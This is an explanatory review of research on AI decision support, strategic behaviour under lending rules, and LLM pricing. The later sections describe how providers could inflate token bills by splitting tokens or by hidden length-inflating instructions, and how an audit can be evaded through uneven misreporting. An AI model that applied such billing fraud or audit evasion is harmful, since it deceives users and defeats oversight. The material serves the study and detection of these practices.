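Doctors and emergency services often make a series of decisions, each affecting the next, rather than a single decision like labelling a photo. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a game that requires a series of decisions. They recruited 1,600 people online, who played ten games each. Players earned £9 an hour, and the top 10% earned double.

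The game takes place in a forest of 10 × 10 squares, some on fire. Each turn, the player puts out the fire on one square. The other fires may spread to neighbouring squares, and each burns out after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the player's score is the number of squares still healthy.

An AI agent that learned the game by trial and error rates every burning square from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The player may choose only squares whose rating is within ε of the best. If the ratings are 1, 0.93, 0.85 and 0, for example, an ε of 0.1 leaves two squares to choose from and an ε of 0.2 leaves three. At ε = 1 the player can choose any burning square, while at ε = 0 the AI in effect plays alone.

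The system also gives a small random boost to every rating except the best. This makes players' average results change smoothly with ε, so a search algorithm can try a few values, discard the ranges that do badly and look more closely at the rest. On data from the study, this search got closer to the best value than evenly spaced trials did with the same number of games.

Players did best with ε around 0.1. Their results were 29.65% better than those of unaided players and 2.31% better than those of the AI agent alone. The score is the number of squares that catch fire, with later ones counting slightly less. If unaided players lost 40 squares in a game, supported players would lose about 28 and the AI agent alone about 29.

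Most of the 30% gain therefore comes from the AI, which would have achieved about 28% without any human player. Only the 2.31% gain shows complementarity, and it is less certain. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues found a statistically significant difference, and performance exceeded the AI's at several values of ε. But they appear to have picked the best value using the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage.

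### What Counterfact adds

The ε scale also shows how a system could avoid ever lowering the average quality of decisions, which the group promises in Counterfact, its second ERC project. At one end of the scale the person decides alone, and at the other the AI does, so the best value of ε does at least as well on average as either. This holds only if the search finds that value and the people and the task stay the same afterwards. Even then, the system could still cause counterfactual harm.

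Counterfact aims to extend this guarantee to decision support more generally. According to CORDIS's *Advancing decision support with counterfactual reasoning*, the project will also use similarities between what-if situations to reduce the data and computation needed. The monotonicity assumption already does this for prediction sets by letting seven answers stand in for 120.

The project also aims to help people learn from their own past decisions. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, a conference tutorial by Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), describes psychological research behind this idea. In one study, pilots reporting on near-accidents wrote about how things could have gone better and then about what they planned to do differently. For instance, a pilot who had misunderstood a controller might resolve to repeat every instruction back.

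### Does the wider evidence support the approach?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference.

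The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. One set of experiments had both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

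Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Forced choice directly addresses this problem by removing that judgement. Over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis gave advice and let the person make the final decision, and its search ended before the group published its experiments on people. In both of those experiments, the AI was better than the participants, a situation in which combining people and AI usually fails. The wildfire result is therefore an exception to the pattern, but it comes from one game and the margin was small.

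Other researchers would rather teach people when to trust AI than remove the need for that judgement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice, human–AI combinations with this feedback tended to outperform the better of the human or AI alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, while those without it fell short by 0.31. The uncertainty range for the first estimate includes zero, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback. Still, if teaching works, it would let experts choose from all the options and avoid the harm caused by excluding the right answer.

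A strong AI can also discourage people from correcting it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this the "dominance trap" and found it in an analysis of seven clinical case studies. Forced choice may help, because the person still has to decide whenever the set contains more than one option. But it also limits correction, since nobody can choose an answer that the AI has removed. Campagner and colleagues class the group's work as research on deferral, in which an AI hands some decisions over to a person, and argue that such work has little bearing on ordinary systems that give a judgement on every case. The label fits prediction sets poorly, because the person makes every final choice. But the criticism is partly fair, because a hospital whose software gives single answers would have to replace or adapt it before the group's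 findings applied.

Even a real improvement may be too small to justify the effort. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that complementarity is a yes-or-no measure that ignores the size of the improvement and what it takes to achieve. In the wildfire game, a person has to make every move to improve on the AI by about 2%. This could be worthwhile for real fires, but not for many routine tasks. The group doesn't have a full answer to this objection yet, but Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues call for research into what determines the size of the improvement.

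The other main weakness is that all of this evidence about people comes from photo labelling and what the researchers call a "toy" game. The papers often refer to "experts", but the participants were members of the public recruited online. Doctors might know more that the AI doesn't, such as what a patient told them, which would make complementarity easier to achieve. They might also lose more from having to choose from the set, because they would more often have been right on their own when the set leaves out the answer.

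The group acknowledges this gap and gives cost as one reason for it. The photo study cost £7,150 and the wildfire study £5,280, even without specialists. The group also cites a study in which Ayush Jain and colleagues tested a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. The tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This supports giving clinicians a list, but not necessarily requiring them to choose from it. Counterfact's planned studies with experts could test that requirement directly.

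## What has the group found about people and companies that adapt to algorithms?

Gomez Rodriguez's group studies strategic behaviour, in which people or companies change what they do or report because they know how an algorithm will decide or pay. It studies this behaviour between banks and loan applicants, and between companies that sell AI and their customers. The two sides in these relationships have less closely shared goals than in medical diagnosis, where software is meant to help a doctor reach the correct answer.

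### Loan applicants who know the rule

A bank that publishes its lending rule gives applicants a reason to change the information the rule uses. In *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2019) point out that some of these changes are real improvements, although much of the earlier research treated them as gaming and tried to protect the algorithm against them. For example, an applicant who pays off credit card debt to get a loan is also more likely to repay the loan. They therefore asked which rule a bank should publish if it knows applicants will react. *Management Science* published the work in 2024.

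In their model, the bank first announces π(x), the probability that it will approve an applicant with features x, such as income and debt. An applicant can change from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that makes π(x′) − c(x, x′) largest. The bank's average profit per applicant is the average of

π(x) · (P(x) − γ)

over the features that applicants end up with. P(x) is the probability that someone with features x repays, and γ is the cost of making a loan, measured in repaid loans.

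The paper has a small example with three groups of applicants and γ = 0.1. Moving up one group costs an applicant 0.3, and moving from the bottom to the top costs 1.2.

| Group | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying | Approval if the bank ignores reactions | Approval under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 40% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Bottom | 50% | 40% | 100% | 0% |

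A bank that ignores how applicants react approves everyone, because even the bottom group is profitable. Nobody then has a reason to improve, and the bank earns 0.48 per applicant. The best rule approves everyone in the top group and gives each applicant in the middle group a 70% chance. The bottom group moves to the middle, because that chance of a loan is worth more than the effort. The middle group moves to the top, because the extra 30% chance is worth exactly as much as the effort, and applicants in the model improve when they are indifferent. The bank now earns 0.66. Without randomness, it would have to give everyone in a group the same answer. It could then earn at most 0.63, by approving the top and middle groups, which would leave the middle group with no reason to improve.

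The method maximises the bank's profit but leaves applicants worse off. Under the simple rule, everyone got a loan without any effort, whereas half of them now have to improve just to get a 70% chance of one. Tsirtsis and colleagues leave fairness constraints to future work.

Finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, but it becomes easier if getting worse is free and the costs of successive improvements add up. Suppose the bank ranks types of applicant by how likely they are to repay. It then only needs to consider giving each profitable type the same approval chance as the type above it, or that chance minus the cost of moving up one step. An algorithm based on this closely matched an exhaustive search on synthetic data, though there is no proof of how far its rule could be from the best one. For other kinds of cost, a slower algorithm adjusts one type's approval chance at a time until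 no single change helps, so it can miss the best rule.

The researchers tested this second algorithm on a bank's credit card records. Its rule earned more than a rule that ignored customers' reactions and more than the best strict cut-off. The records were real, but the researchers calculated the reactions, assuming that customers were rational and fully informed and could not erase past overdue payments.

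The most doubtful assumption is that P(x) stays the same after people react. This is reasonable if customers pay off their debts, but not if they move the debts where the bank can't see them. The bank would then approve people who only look like good borrowers, and the calculated gain could disappear. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that features can lose their predictive power this way.

### Charging for tokens the model did not use

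Companies that sell access to language models usually charge a fixed price per token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. But the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The company could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" instead, and charge for four. The user sees the same word either way and cannot check how many tokens the model wrote.

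Companies could be more open by publishing the probabilities the model used to choose each token. Users could then challenge a split that the model could not have produced, since many models choose only among the most likely next tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that would survive such a challenge is NP-hard. But a dishonest company doesn't need the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens further and reports the result only if the model could have produced it.

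With a small Llama model, this program raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the model could choose among tokens that made up 99% of the probability. The increase fell to 1.8% at 95% and to 0.28% at 90%. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the program over a wide range of profit margins. These results are for a setting with a lot of randomness, which is common in creative writing. Without openness, a company could report every character as a separate token. Openness would therefore limit this kind of overcharging considerably, but not remove the incentive.

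The group's preferred remedy is to charge per character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a company would gain by reporting the more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text. Since any text can be split into single characters, a bill that is the sum of the token prices must equal the sum of the prices of the characters.

A company could charge per character and keep its average profit margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and four characters per token, for example, it would charge $2.50 per million characters. Its profit would vary between answers, but in a test with the same Llama model, a company with a 20% margin would still have made a profit on 92.4% of them. The loss-making answers had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often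 do. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, which could reduce these losses but would make some languages more expensive to use.

Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a company paid per character could still make its model wordier. Their remedy also does little for hidden reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. Companies bill for this text without showing it, so users can't count its characters.

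### Can an auditor catch it?

In Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, the group turned from removing the incentive to detecting the fraud. The paper appeared at AISTATS 2026, a conference on AI and statistics. It assumes a trusted auditor who has access to the model's probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the number the company reported. The difference is E. A running score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

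1 + λE,

where λ controls how strongly the score reacts. The auditor flags the company if the score goes above 20.

If the company is honest, E is zero on average and the score has no tendency to grow, so the chance that it ever goes above 20 is at most one in 20. If the company overreports, the score tends to grow exponentially. With λ = 0.07, the value for the Llama model, and exactly three extra tokens per answer, it would pass 20 at the 16th answer. In practice E varies, which slows detection. In experiments with simulated companies, the audit still caught the dishonest ones within about 70 answers, and it flagged none of the honest ones in 150 audits of each.

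*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a company that knows how the audit works can evade it. In the paper's tests, a company overreported tokens heavily on some answers and underreported them slightly on the rest. It inflated its total bill by 50.85% over 1,000 answers without being flagged, because the many small reductions kept the score down. The group's guarantee does not rule this out. When λ is fixed, as in the group's experiments, the guarantee requires that E not vary too much, and this strategy makes E vary enormously. The figure of 70 answers therefore applies to companies that add a few tokens at a time, not to those that tailor their reports to evade the audit.

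Hoque and colleagues also found that the auditor's estimate was usually too high even when the reports were honest, which gives a dishonest company more room to overreport. This seems to contradict the group's proof that the estimate is correct on average. The discrepancy may be because Hoque and colleagues used existing collections of reasoning text, while the group audited answers that the models had just written.

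Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit needs evidence the company doesn't control, such as a receipt signed by secure hardware that counts the tokens. The group had already suggested secure hardware in its paper on pricing, so the two sides partly agree. The group's audit also depends on access that companies may refuse. The audit paper cites a provision of the EU's AI Act that gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances, but the Act is mainly about safety and fundamental rights, not billing.

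### Evidence from real services

The group argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to overcharge by splitting tokens, and that carmakers and banks have cheated when customers couldn't check what they were getting. This makes the risk plausible, but it isn't evidence that AI companies overcharge this way, and the group's papers don't accuse any of them of it.

The closest evidence from real services concerns a different practice, in which companies secretly make their models write more, for instance by adding a hidden instruction to each request. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of doing this on four models, and each made the average answer more than ten times as long. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average. In the same comparison, the group's token splitting increased the token count by a factor of only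 1.3 to 1.5. Charging per character would not prevent companies from lengthening answers this way, because the longer answers do contain more characters.

To detect stretched answers, Chen and colleagues send each question twice, once with an added request for a longer answer. If the company has already stretched its answers, the request makes little difference. This test flagged 7 of 15 real services. In the laboratory, it wrongly flagged honest services less than 2% of the time, but a model trained to be thorough might also be flagged. The result is therefore a reason to investigate those services, but it doesn't prove that they cheat. The test also can't detect token splitting, because it relies on the reported counts being accurate.

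Chen and colleagues cite an earlier audit of companies that resell access to models. The audit found billing deviations of up to 62.8%, which suggests that some bills are wrong but does not establish that token splitting is the cause.

### Computation that adds little

A company can also earn more from longer answers without deceiving anyone. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, for example to reason at length or to write several answers and pick the best. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that companies have an incentive to use too much of it, even when they compete.

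In one of the group's examples, a company can run its model in two modes. One is right 70% of the time and costs the company $0.25, while the other is right 90% of the time and costs $1. The company charges 25% more than its costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents. The cheaper mode leaves the user $1.09 better off and earns the company $0.06, while the more expensive mode leaves the user $0.55 better off and earns the company $0.25. The only competitor's best offer is worth $0.38 to the user, so the company keeps the customer either way and chooses the expensive mode. This reduces the combined gain to the user and the company from $1.15 to $0.80.

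The paper proposes a reverse second-price auction, in which companies compete to serve a user and the runner-up's offer determines the payment. The user gives a platform some typical questions, and each company bids a quality, expressed in money, and a price. The company with the largest difference between the two wins. The user pays

the winner's quality − (the runner-up's quality − the runner-up's price).

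Suppose company A can offer a quality worth 10 at a cost of 4, and company B a quality worth 8 at a cost of 3. If both bid their costs as prices, A offers the user a surplus of 6 and B a surplus of 5. A wins and receives 10 − 5 = 5, so it makes a profit of 1. The user keeps a surplus of 5, the same as B offered.

Neither company can do better with a different price. A's own price doesn't affect its payment, so raising it would only risk losing the auction. B could win by bidding a price below 2, but it would then be paid 8 − 6 = 2 and lose 1. The auction also removes the incentive to use too much computation. If A raised its quality to 11 at a cost of 5.5, it would be paid 6 and its profit would fall to 0.5. Under the current system of charging a margin on costs, the same change would increase its profit.

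The researchers compared the auction with an ordinary market in two simulations, using published models and prices. In the first, nine Llama and Qwen models competed to answer school mathematics questions. Each model wrote several answers and chose the best. In the ordinary market, users and companies together missed out on 16% of the possible gain. The auction cut the number of answers written per question from 16 to two and made users 29% better off. In the second simulation, which used three models that reason at length, the ordinary market lost only about 0.6% of the possible gain, and the auction made users 2.8% better off. The problem may be small in some markets. These figures also depend on the researchers' assumptions, including a 25% margin and a value of $0.008 for each percentage point of accuracy.

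The auction needs a reliable way to measure quality, which is easier for mathematics or coding than for open-ended questions. The model also assumes that all users value quality equally and that companies don't collude. In the example above, if B agreed to offer a surplus of only 1, A would receive 9 instead of 5.

Companies might not want to take part either. Their profit fell by 28% in the simulation with nine models, though it tripled in the one with three. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that users would join first because they usually gain, and that companies would follow to reach them.
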